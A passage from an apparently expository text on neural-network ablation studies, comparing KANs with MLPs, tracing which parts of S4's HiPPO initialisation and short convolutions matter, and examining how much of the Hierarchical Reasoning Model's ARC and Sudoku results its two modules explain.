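Liu and colleagues reported that small KANs matched or beat larger MLPs at fitting formulas. But KANs and MLPs differ in several ways, including the amount of computation they need. By the formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), a KAN edge with a cubic spline on five intervals has 11 parameters and takes about 262 arithmetic operations, while an MLP weight is one parameter and takes two operations. A KAN can therefore need more than ten times as much computation as an MLP with the same number of parameters.

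Yu and colleagues compared the two designs at equal parameters and again at equal operations.

| Type of task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | 8 | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, level on 1 |
| Images | 8 | MLP ahead throughout |
| Audio | 2 | MLP ahead on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP ahead on 1, the other depends on what is matched |
| Formulas | 8 | KAN ahead on 7 at equal parameters, roughly level at equal operations |

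They then gave the MLP B-spline activation functions. With these, it matched or beat the KAN on all eight formulas, and it matched the KAN on two of the data tables where the ordinary MLP had trailed. Whether the spline came before or after the weights made little difference, and neither did giving every edge its own spline. On images, splines barely helped the MLP. The useful ingredient for formulas is therefore the flexible curve, which suits smooth functions of a few variables, and the theorem-inspired arrangement of curves on edges isn't needed.

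Yu and colleagues recorded the best test score reached at any point in training, so the test data leaked into the reported results. On the data tables they tried 144 combinations of width, grid, degree and range for the KAN and 12 of width and activation for the MLP, so the leakage probably favoured the KAN and doesn't explain the MLP's wins. But the MLPs on those tables had normalisation layers and the KANs did not. Outside the formula tasks, no KAN in the main comparison had more than 16 units in a layer, so the results are weaker evidence about wide KANs.

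Unequal treatment can also favor the baseline. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2024) gave each MLP neuron its own learned activation function and got a median accuracy of 0.91 on a three-class problem from 3D printing, compared with 0.53 for a KAN. The KAN ran on default settings, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about the KAN design.

### A cheaper kind of spline

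The later result most favourable to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks comes from computing the curves differently. Only a few pieces of a spline are active at any point, so a program can look up the right interval and ignore the rest. The amount of computation then doesn't depend on the number of intervals. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Pozdnyakov and Schwaller, 2025) uses such lookup tables to build layers from functions of two variables. Each function takes four multiplications and four additions, so a layer needs twice as many operations as an ordinary layer of the same shape. With 12 intervals along each axis, it has about 85 times as many parameters.

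They tested this design against MLPs with the same overall layout. In imitating a large random network with 32 inputs, the lookup network needed up to 6 times fewer operations for the same accuracy and ran about 1.8 times as fast on an H100 graphics processor. In predicting the energies of distorted methane molecules, it was more than 10 times as fast at equal accuracy. In image networks, it cut operations by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet, though they had not yet written fast code for those layers.

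The baseline was better than in most such comparisons because the MLPs were not undertrained. Halving their training on the random-network task hardly changed their scores. These results refute any general claim that KANs lose to MLPs on tasks other than fitting formulas. They also weaken Yu and colleagues' comparison at equal operation counts, which partly measured an inefficient way of evaluating splines.

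But they are not evidence for the theorem that functions of one variable are enough. Pozdnyakov and Schwaller found that two-variable functions were more accurate and easier to train. Very fine grids, which the theorem's jagged curves would need, made the results worse even with unlimited training data. The useful ingredient is probably a large number of parameters that take little computation to use. In the random-network test, the MLPs had only ReLU activations, which consist of two straight pieces, while the network they imitated was smooth. An MLP with learned smooth activations would therefore be a useful further control.

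### Cubing fifteen numbers

*Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, by Gaonkar, Jain and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger advantage for the KAN. On a dataset of 15 numbers and their cubes, the MLP had a mean squared error of 2,599.6, compared with 15.3 for the KAN.

They say little about how they tuned the MLP. They mention the Adam optimizer, a learning-rate schedule and a grid search, but not the settings searched, the number of layers in the MLP, the number of seeds, or whether they rescaled the cubes. Rescaling matters because networks train poorly on large raw targets. They also describe improving the weaker model repeatedly until both performed similarly on every dataset, which is hard to reconcile with errors that differ by a factor of 170.

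The KAN's operation count is more informative. Gaonkar and colleagues give it as 357, which by their own formula is exactly the count for one degree-4 spline on four intervals. Liu and colleagues say that with one input and one layer, a KAN is just a spline fit. A degree-4 spline contains x³ exactly, so the test compared a network with a model that could represent the target exactly. Fitting a cubic polynomial by least squares, the obvious simple baseline, would have zero error apart from rounding, so even 15.3 is a poor score by comparison.

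### When ingredients need each other

If adding one ingredient of an elaborate design to a plain network reproduces the design's gain, that ingredient is sufficient in that network and on those tasks, but the original design may work for a different reason. Second-order dynamics improved neural ODEs that had no Hamiltonian, but using a Hamiltonian also improved pendulum predictions without them. The two may be partial substitutes, in which case it would be wrong to credit either one with the whole gain.

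A failed move is harder to interpret. The ingredient may be useless, or the move may have changed it, as when a penalty replaces a structure built into the network. It may also depend on another ingredient. Suppose a plain network scores 70, and so does a network with either A or B, but a network with both scores 80:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 | 70 |
| With A | 70 | 80 |

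Adding A to the plain network doesn't improve the score, but removing A from the full design lowers it by 10 points. The first test alone would suggest that A is useless, and the second that A is responsible for the whole gain. We have to train all four versions (with neither component, each one alone, and both) to see that the gain requires both components.

Kemunto and colleagues may have found such a pair in the velocity Verlet solver and a Hamiltonian H that is the sum of a function of momentum and a function of position. Verlet normally keeps energy errors small over long simulations, but its guarantee requires this form, and nothing forced their network to learn an H that has it. On the one seed they tried, switching the trained network from the ordinary solver to Verlet raised the energy drift from 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.71 × 10⁻⁴. A network with the split built in might benefit from Verlet,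 but they leave that experiment for later work.

Testing every combination of the listed ingredients can still miss the source of a gain, which may be a part that nobody highlighted, such as the short convolutions in some sequence models.

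## State-space sequence models and the HiPPO matrix

A sequence model reads a series of inputs, such as words, sound samples or pixels, and often has to use information from much earlier in the series. State-space models do this with an equation from control engineering. S4, the first of them to do very well on long sequences, combined that equation with a theorem about how to summarise past inputs. Researchers then removed S4's mathematics piece by piece, retraining the model each time, which produced a fairly complete record of what its scores depended on.

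### A state that summarises the past

A linear state-space layer takes an input signal u(t) and maintains a list of N numbers, the state x(t). Its output is y(t):

x′ = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx.

The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, B how the input changes the state, and C how the layer computes its output from the state. For data that arrive in steps, the layer uses the recurrence xₖ = Āxₖ₋₁ + B̄uₖ, where Ā and B̄ follow from A, B and a step size Δ. The output is then a weighted sum of current and past inputs, with weight CĀʲB̄ on the input from j steps ago. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) uses this sum to train S4 on all positions at once, and the recurrence to generate output one step at a time with little computation.

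Repeated multiplication by Ā can shrink or amplify past inputs exponentially. If the state is a single number and Ā = 0.99, an input from 1,000 steps ago keeps 0.00004 of its original weight. If Ā = 1.01, its weight grows about 21,000-fold. A carelessly chosen A therefore either loses information about distant inputs or makes the layer unstable.

HiPPO, a theory from 2020, chooses A so that the state holds the coefficients of a polynomial approximating the input's history. Counting rows and columns from 0, the matrix is

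- Aₙₖ = −√((2n+1)(2k+1)) below the diagonal (n > k),
- Aₙₖ = −(n+1) on the diagonal (n = k),
- Aₙₖ = 0 above it,

with Bₙ = √(2n+1). The first two numbers in the state then follow

x₀′ = −x₀ + u,  x₁′ = −√3·x₀ − 2x₁ + √3·u.

Solving these equations shows that x₀ is a running average in which an input from t time units ago has weight e⁻ᵗ. In x₁ the same input has weight √3(2e⁻²ᵗ − e⁻ᵗ), which is positive for the last 0.69 time units and negative before that, so x₁ measures whether the input has recently risen or fallen. With a constant input of 1, x₀ settles at 1 and x₁ at 0. Each further number adds finer detail about the input's history.

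S4 uses the HiPPO matrix only as the starting value of A, which training then changes.

### What the S4 ablation compared

Gu, Goel and Ré compared the HiPPO matrix with a random full matrix and a random diagonal matrix as starting values. They trained models with at most 100,000 weights on small photographs from CIFAR-10, unrolled into sequences of 1,024 pixels. Every version fitted the training pictures perfectly, but accuracy on held-out pictures differed by more than 15 percentage points.

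In S4, A is also the sum of a well-behaved ("normal") matrix and a low-rank correction, which makes the weights fast to compute. Random matrices of this form also did badly, so the gain did not come from the form. With light regularisation, the full S4 scored 84.27%.

This retrained ablation shows that the starting values mattered a great deal for these models. But all the alternatives were random, so the experiment doesn't show whether the starting values need to encode polynomials or only need to avoid forgetting and instability.

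### Simplifying the matrix

The simplest A is diagonal, because each number in the state then evolves separately. A change of coordinates can make almost every matrix diagonal, but for HiPPO that change involves entries larger than 10²⁴ when N = 64, which ordinary computer arithmetic can't handle, so S4 needed the low-rank correction and a complicated algorithm.

Ankit Gupta then found that simply deleting the correction worked nearly as well. His model is called DSS. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, proved that, as N grows, deleting the correction and halving B gives the same dynamics as the full HiPPO matrix. This is a peculiarity of HiPPO, since adding a random correction to the matrix changes its behaviour completely. They also introduced S4D, a diagonal version of S4 whose weights take two lines of code to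 compute, and tried three starts:

- **S4D-LegS** is HiPPO without the correction.
- **S4D-Inv** uses a short formula that approximates the eigenvalues of S4D-LegS.
- **S4D-Lin** sets Aₙ = −½ + iπn. Each number in the state is then a wave that fades at a fixed rate, and the frequencies are evenly spaced.

*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduces S5, which replaces S4's many separate single-input systems with one system that takes all the inputs together. S5 keeps a diagonal HiPPO initialization.

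The usual benchmark is the Long Range Arena, six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 steps. In the hardest, Path-X, the model reads a 128-by-128 picture as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and must decide whether a path connects two points. The benchmark counts a failure on Path-X as 50%, which distorts the average, so the table also gives the average of the other five tasks.

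| Model | All six | Other five | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, as first published | 80.5 | 79.0 | 88.1 |
| S4, 2022 settings | 86.1 | 84.0 | 96.4 |
| DSS | 81.9 | 80.7 | 87.8 |
| S4D-LegS | 84.9 | 83.5 | 92.0 |
| S4D-Inv | 85.5 | 84.0 | 92.8 |
| S4D-Lin | 78.4 | 84.1 | chance |
| S5 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 98.6 |

On five of the six tasks, evenly spaced waves did as well as the full HiPPO matrix. Both S4 rows use the same HiPPO initialization. The five-point gain between them on those tasks came from ordinary changes, such as reading the sequence in both directions, gating the output and using a different learning-rate schedule.

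The starting values still can't be arbitrary. The S4D paper reports that multiplying all the frequencies by 100 or by 0.01 lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures by 5 to 8 points, while drawing them at random from the right range lowered it by less than half a point. A diagonal matrix with HiPPO's own eigenvalues (−1, −2, −3 and so on), which produces decay but no waves, lost 5.5 points on the pictures and 10.2 on speech. The useful ingredient therefore seems to be a good spread of frequencies with a sensible rate of decay, which both HiPPO and other formulas supply.

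Orvieto and colleagues took this further in 2023 with the linear recurrent unit, which starts from simply chosen eigenvalues and does not use HiPPO. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) reports that the unit still needed a tailored initialisation and an extra normalisation step to do well on the Long Range Arena.

### A theorem about a different equation

For its first year S4 also had a gap in its theory. The 2020 theorem is about the equation

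x′ = (1/t)Ax + (1/t)Bu,

whose state summarises the whole history evenly, however long it gets. S4 uses the same A and B but drops the factor 1/t. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, acknowledge that the matrix then "had no mathematical interpretation" and that nobody knew how S4 really handled long sequences. Two of them, Gu and Ré, had written the S4 paper.

They then explained what the state represents without the 1/t factor. It still holds polynomial coefficients, but the polynomials run along a warped time axis, and an input from s time units ago has weight proportional to e⁻ˢ. S4 therefore starts training with a summary that favors recent inputs, whereas the original theorem described one that weights all past inputs equally. The step size Δ sets how fast the weights decay, with a typical memory of 1/Δ steps. S4's usual values of Δ, from 0.001 to 0.1, give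 memories of 10 to 1,000 steps, which is short for Path-X. Lowering Δ helped S4 reach 96% on that task.

The new theory also gives a testable prediction for the task of outputting a signal with a delay of 1,000 steps. A variant of S4 built on Fourier waves has a memory of exactly 2/Δ steps, so the best Δ should be 0.002. The error was 0.008 at that value, 0.141 at half of it and 0.126 at double (guessing gives 0.43). The theory is clearly useful for choosing settings, but it describes the layer before training, and training can change A substantially. In the S4D paper's speech experiments, accuracy was 90.7% when A and B were trained and 85.3% when they were fixed at their HiPPO values. On CIFAR-10 images, training them made almost no difference.

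### Letting the data choose the start

Results on the Long Range Arena also seemed to show that state-space models were far better than transformers, the architecture behind most language models, at using distant information. The published averages were 86.1 for S4 and 53.7 for the transformer. Amos and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the training procedure, because the benchmark's convention was to start from random weights, while people who use transformers in practice nearly always pretrain them.

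Before training on the labels, each model was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of the task's own training sequences, using no other data. Half of the pixels were hidden in the image tasks, and 15% of the characters in the text tasks.

The 32-point gap closed in two steps. A larger transformer with a more modern way of encoding positions scored 74.3 from random weights, which left a gap of 12 points. After pretraining, the transformer scored 86.2 and S4 86.8. Extra compute doesn't explain the gain, because the transformer still rose from 75.0 to 85.0 on pictures and from 79.1 to 90.6 on text when the total number of training passes was held fixed and 40% of them were spent on pretraining. S4 keeps an advantage on the longest sequences. It scored 87.1 on a 65,536-step version of Path-X, where the transformer needed too much compute to run.

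Amos and colleagues also repeated the HiPPO ablation with and without pretraining. They included an even simpler model, the diagonal linear RNN, which has a diagonal matrix and no continuous-time equation. Its "designed" initialization is the one its inventors recommend for long sequences.

| Model and start | Pretrained | ListOps | Text | Image | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, HiPPO | no | 59.6 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 96.4 |
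| S4, random | no | 59.9 | 88.3 | 75.6 | 73.6 |
| S4, HiPPO | yes | 61.3 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 96.9 |
| S4, random | yes | 61.5 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 91.1 |
| Diagonal RNN, designed | no | 57.5 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 92.3 |
| Diagonal RNN, random | no | 39.6 | 73.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Diagonal RNN, designed | yes | 60.5 | 89.9 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Diagonal RNN, random | yes | 56.8 | 89.1 | 81.8 | 94.6 |

Pretraining cut the average benefit of HiPPO initialization in S4 from 8.5 points to under 2, and most of the remaining benefit is on Path-X. Even without pretraining, HiPPO helped S4 only on the two image tasks, while random initialization did slightly better on text and on ListOps, a task of nested list operations. HiPPO seems to substitute here for something the model can mostly learn from unlabelled data.

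The weights that S4 learned in pretraining support this. On text, they decayed faster than HiPPO's, and on Path-X they had peaks 128 steps apart, which is the width of the image. HiPPO is the same for every dataset, so it can't supply either pattern.

### The short convolution

Later state-space models for language changed the recurrence. Mamba2 is the best-known descendant of S4. Gated DeltaNet belongs to a related family, linear attention, which replaces the transformer's search through all earlier words with a running matrix of fixed size. Both are used in large models. Falcon-H1 combines Mamba2 with ordinary attention, and Qwen3-Next does the same with Gated DeltaNet.

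Both also contain a small component that gets little attention, a convolution over the last four positions. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, isolated it and called his version a Canon layer. For the vector hₜ at position t, it computes

hₜ′ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the w are learned weights. The layer can go in four places in each block: before the attention or recurrence, inside it, before the MLP, and inside the MLP. In a small transformer this adds less than half a percent to the parameters.

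Suppose a text contains "A B", and later "A" again, and the model should predict B. To look up B at the second A, the model needs the vector at B to already record that A came just before it. A transformer normally uses a whole attention layer to copy that information one position forward, but a short convolution, such as a Canon layer, can do it with very little computation. On sequences of 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of 128 numbers for this kind of recall, but only 16 with a Canon layer.

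Allen-Zhu trained models from scratch on five artificial tasks, with three difficulty levels and four model sizes for most of them. All models had the same data and number of steps, and he reported the best of several learning rates. The simplest recurrent model was gated linear attention (GLA), whose running matrix W follows

Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

The matrix decays by a factor αₜ and then stores a new value vₜ under a key kₜ. Gated DeltaNet also erases part of what the matrix held under that key.

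Without its convolution, Mamba2 fell to the level of plain GLA. With Canon layers, GLA went from following one link in a chain of facts to following four, and matched or beat the standard Mamba2. He then gave all three models Canon layers:

| Ability | Task | Result with Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | follow a chain of links | about equal |
| Reasoning breadth | list everything an item depends on | Mamba2 behind the other two |
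| Knowledge capacity | memorise invented biographies | about equal |
| Using knowledge | arithmetic without written steps | GLA behind the other two |
| Structure | produce sentences of an artificial grammar | about equal |

The more elaborate recurrences add only marginal gains once every model has the convolution. Placing the convolution only outside the recurrence, as Canon layers, often worked as well as building it in. Gated DeltaNet is a partial exception, because without any convolution it kept most of its ability to reason over text in its context, though it lost its arithmetic and grammar abilities. Its erasing step probably partly substitutes for the convolution.

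These tests measure how fast models learn under a fixed budget, and Allen-Zhu says that longer training might remove some differences. He also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. In those runs, GLA with Canon layers beat Mamba2 and matched Gated DeltaNet, but scores on some tests varied by up to 9 points between seeds, so a match is weak evidence. He reports the same ordering in preliminary runs with 1 to 8 billion parameters and at least ten times as much text.

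These experiments don't test HiPPO, because Allen-Zhu varied the convolution and the recurrence but not the starting values. They do show how comparing whole models can lead researchers to credit the wrong component. This also happened with small puzzle solvers, where much of the gain comes from plain recurrence.

### Useful for discovery, necessary in the product

A good defence of HiPPO is that it led people to models that work, including some that do not use the HiPPO matrix. Before S4, every model tested on Path-X performed at chance. Gu, Goel and Ré had looked for a diagonal matrix that performed well but failed to find one. Gupta found one by deleting a term from the HiPPO matrix, and the formula for S4D-Inv came from studying the eigenvalues of the remaining matrix. S4D-Lin came from the Fourier variant of HiPPO.

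HiPPO makes training more reliable on Path-X, the hardest case. When Smith and colleagues retrained S5 from random initializations, it never beat chance on this task. With the HiPPO initialization, it scored 98.6%, provided the model kept the continuous-time equation. With the S4D-Inv formula, which approximates HiPPO's eigenvalues, it scored 97.5%. With the evenly spaced frequencies of S4D-Lin, one run reached 96.8% and the others stayed at chance.

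Whether mathematics helped someone discover a model is a separate question from whether the finished model needs it. We can trace how each model came from the last, but we can't test whether someone would have tried evenly spaced waves without HiPPO. We can test whether a model needs the structure by retraining without it. A carefully designed initialization such as HiPPO's looks close to necessary for solving Path-X reliably without pretraining, but unnecessary for most of the other tasks or after pretraining.

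The theory has led to useful discoveries, which is a good reason to keep working on it. But anyone who wants to rely on S4's state to summarize past inputs still has to check the trained model directly, for instance by trying to reconstruct earlier inputs from its state.

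## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model on ARC puzzles

Like a state-space model, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) repeatedly updates a state, which it uses to solve puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues presented it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025) as a brain-inspired design with a slow module and a fast one. When other groups retrained it without the two modules, it kept most of its performance.

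### Two modules inside a loop

HRM takes a puzzle as a grid of symbols and outputs the solved grid. It has about 27 million weights, divided between two four-layer transformers that each keep a state. Wang and colleagues intended the high-level module for slow planning and the low-level module for quick, detailed work. One refinement pass goes as follows:

1. The low-level module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the high-level state.
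2. The high-level module updates its state once, using the low-level state.
3. Both steps repeat, and an output layer reads an answer from the high-level state.

An outer loop then starts another pass up to 16 times, each from the states where the last one ended. After every pass, training compares the model's answer with the correct one and updates the weights. A learned halting signal can end the loop early.

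As evidence for the brain analogy, Wang and colleagues measured how many dimensions each state effectively uses. After training on Sudoku, the high-level state used about 90 and the low-level state about 30. That ratio of 3 is close to the 2.25 they give for higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. In an untrained copy, both states used about 41, so training creates the difference. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the difference helps the model solve puzzles.

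### The fixed-point argument

Training normally traces an error back through every update, which requires storing every intermediate state. HRM traces it through only the last update of each module, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of updates. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem about fixed points, which are states that a further update leaves unchanged.

If z* is a fixed point of an update F with weights θ, then z* = F(z*, θ). Differentiating both sides gives

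dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state. When J is small enough, the inverse equals I + J + J² + …, and HRM keeps only the first term. Suppose the state is a single number and J = 0.5. The correct factor is 2 and HRM uses 1, so the gradient has the right sign but half the right size. With J = 0.9 it has a tenth of the right size, and with many numbers in the state it can also point in the wrong direction.

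The formula holds only at a fixed point. HRM makes four updates in each pass before the two that the gradient covers, and the design doesn't guarantee that the states have settled by then.

### What the headline score measured

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each task has one or two test inputs and two or three demonstration pairs, each showing an input grid and its correct output. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at each test output. HRM scored 40.3% (usually quoted as 41%) on the public evaluation tasks, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

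Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21.0%. They credit the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's higher score to the hierarchy and the halting mechanism together, so their comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the two modules and how much from the loop around them.

The figure of 27 million weights also excludes a table of learned vectors that HRM uses to identify puzzles. When HRM solves a test input, it receives the input and an identifier for the puzzle, but not the task's demonstrations. It then looks up the vector for that identifier. Every rotated, reflected or recoloured copy of a task has its own vector. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count 448.7 million numbers in this table, or about 876,000 vectors of 512 numbers each. The network's weights make up only about 6% of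 the numbers HRM learns.

### The ARC Prize experiments

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, nine points lower than on the public tasks. That drop is on the high side of normal variation, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. But a model overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which the organisers did not consider meaningful progress.

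They then changed one part at a time and retrained the model. The table gives results on the public evaluation tasks.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with one transformer of equal size | within about 5 points of HRM |
| Train with two refinement passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Train with eight passes instead of one | score doubles |
| Train only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations | 31%, compared with 41% |
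| Use 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | close to the maximum |
| Use 30 copies | within 4% of the maximum |

The transformer did this well without any tuning, and with a single pass it was level with HRM. HRM led when both models used more passes, though the gap narrowed again at higher numbers of passes. The transformer matched HRM's parameter count but not its compute, since one pass through HRM applies 24 layers, counting repeats, while one pass through the transformer applies eight. The remaining five-point gap could therefore come from HRM's hierarchy, its extra computation or the transformer's lack of tuning.

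The outer loop helped mainly during training. ARC Prize found that a model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one pass. Extra passes at test time added much less. The altered copies of tasks also helped more as training data than as extra votes on the final answer. The halting signal, which Wang and colleagues compare to switching between fast and slow thinking, changed the score by only a few points relative to a fixed 16 passes.

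### Training on the evaluation tasks

HRM's training data included the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize argues that this isn't leakage, because the model never trains on the test pairs. A person solving an ARC task also gets to study the demonstrations, though HRM learns from them by adjusting its weights.

HRM can apply a rule to a new input for a task whose demonstrations it has trained on, but it can't attempt a new task without more training, because it has no vector for the task's identifier. The score therefore measures generalisation to new inputs, not to new tasks. This is also true of the hidden-task score, because HRM was trained and tested in a single run that included the hidden tasks' demonstrations.

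Training HRM on only the 400 evaluation tasks, without the other 560 training tasks, lowered its score by about ten points to 31%, so most of the score came from fitting the tasks under test. Even the 31% includes some transfer among the evaluation tasks. An earlier method by Liao and Gu, which trains on one task at a time, scored 21%. ARC Prize expects HRM to score about the same if trained that way, but didn't have time to check.

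HRM's designers told ARC Prize that an earlier version, which read the demonstrations directly, had worked well on larger sets of ARC-like puzzles, but that identifiers worked much better on the small ARC dataset. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that a successor of HRM dropped to zero accuracy when the correct identifier was replaced with a blank or random one. The network was not retrained with the replacements, so one trained to read the demonstrations might still work without identifiers.

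### One module on Sudoku

HRM had also solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, after training on 1,000 examples and altered copies of them. An ordinary transformer of the same size solved none. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level module, doubled the low-level one to eight layers and kept the outer loop. This version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

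Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison on 500 puzzles. A transformer with one state, applied 16 times, solved 51.4%, slightly more than the released HRM. The same kind of network applied once solved at most 0.4%. Rodrigues and Kang picked the best of several saved versions by its score on the test puzzles, and the looped transformer's score fell to 32.6% one epoch later, so its small lead over HRM is weak evidence that it is better. The gap between looping and not looping is far too large for this selection to explain.

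Rodrigues and Kang also tested what the two states do in the trained HRM by replacing one state with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. On Sudoku, swapping in another puzzle's high-level state pushed the output towards that puzzle's solution, while swapping the low-level state had little effect. On mazes, the effects were mostly reversed. Swapping in another maze's low-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth pass onwards, while the high-level state mattered little until the last pass. The labels "planner" and "worker" therefore don't describe a fixed division of labour, and someone who monitored only the supposed planner would miss much of the route-finding on mazes.

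### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) rebuilt HRM with a single two-layer network of about 7 million weights, again not counting the identifier table. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists the work as its first-place paper. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) singled out refinement loops as what people were now using the benchmark to demonstrate.

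TRM traces errors through a full cycle of seven updates instead of using the fixed-point argument. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that in Wang and colleagues' chart the states are still changing when the theorem is supposed to apply, even though the chart uses many more updates than their experiments. The table shows what happened on Sudoku-Extreme when she changed one part and retrained.

| Version | Puzzles solved (%) |
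|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for the two kinds of update | 82.4 |
| Four layers with fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Seven states | 77.6 |
| Attention, as in HRM | 74.7 |
| One state | 71.9 |
| HRM's cheap gradient | 56.5 |
| HRM itself | 55.0 |

Restoring HRM's one-step gradient approximation lowered TRM's accuracy by 31 points, more than any other change, and left it almost level with HRM. A solver that searches for a fixed point made training slower and generalisation worse, so these results don't show that a better fixed point was all HRM needed.

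Part of TRM's lead over HRM on Sudoku comes from replacing attention with a plain layer that mixes all 81 cells. When TRM uses attention, as HRM does, its lead is about 20 points instead of 32. The plain layer suits a small fixed grid, but TRM solved no mazes with it.

The gradient result may also explain why the inner updates seemed unimportant in ARC Prize's experiments, since HRM gives most of them no direct training signal. In TRM, where the gradient covers more of them, the number of updates mattered a lot on Sudoku, and accuracy fell to 73.7% with fewer updates.

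TRM is simpler than HRM, but it still has two states and two nested loops. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the states without biology, as one that holds the current answer and one that holds working notes. Merging them forces the network to store both in the same place. Her one-state result seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who lost nothing by removing a module. But they were comparing their model with HRM, at about 55%, while even her one-state version scored 71.9%. A second state may help only once the model is trained well enough to use it.

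### Reasoning or guessing

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the fixed-point assumption on the outer loop. If the assumption holds, HRM should keep a correct answer once it has found one. It did so on the hard Sudokus in the test set. But when they gave it nearly finished grids, with only one row or one cell missing, it stayed on the right answer only about 75% of the time. It sometimes got a puzzle with a single missing cell wrong in every pass.

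Their explanation is that the one-step gradient trains every pass separately to jump from a very hard puzzle to its solution, so the network gets little practice with almost complete grids. When they added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The extra puzzles may also have helped in other ways, so restoring the fixed points may not account for the whole gain.

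Ge and colleagues had explained differently why the approximate gradient works, comparing the method to training an image generator to turn a noisy picture into a clean one in a single step. HRM similarly learns to turn an intermediate state into the answer. On this view the method doesn't need a fixed point, although Ren and Liu's results suggest that it does need training at every stage of completion, just as an image generator trains on many levels of noise.

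Ren and Liu also followed individual puzzles through the passes. The error usually stayed flat for many passes and then dropped to zero in a single pass. In some failures, the state settled at a false fixed point, a wrong grid with few repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. Improving the grid in small steps could not move the state away from this point, because nearby grids had more repeated digits.

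The error on each puzzle drops suddenly, but the drops come at different times, so the average over many puzzles falls smoothly. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining its solution progressively, and their evidence includes a steady rise in average accuracy. That rise would look the same if HRM solved each puzzle in one jump.

Ren and Liu call this guessing, and they raised accuracy by giving the model more guesses. Voting across nine equivalent puzzles, made by renaming the digits, gave 73.2%, and voting across ten saved versions of the network gave 64.2%. Combining both with the easier training puzzles gave 96.9%. This result uses many runs per puzzle, so it isn't comparable with TRM's 87.4% from a single run. Voting also helps models that write out their reasoning step by step, so its benefit is weak evidence of guessing, and the sudden jumps and false fixed points are better evidence.

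### Later recursive models

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared several recursive models and a transformer without recurrence in the same set-up. The table gives the percentage each model solved, with two attempts per puzzle on ARC.

| Task | No recurrence | HRM | TRM | Their model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 98.4 |
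| Mazes | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

Recurrence improves results greatly on Sudoku and mazes but much less on ARC-AGI-1, where HRM leads the non-recurrent network by only seven points. Shakhvalieva and colleagues say they retrained the older models, yet HRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 and TRM's scores on Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1 are identical to the published ones. Retraining is unlikely to reproduce those scores exactly, so the size of their own model's lead is uncertain.

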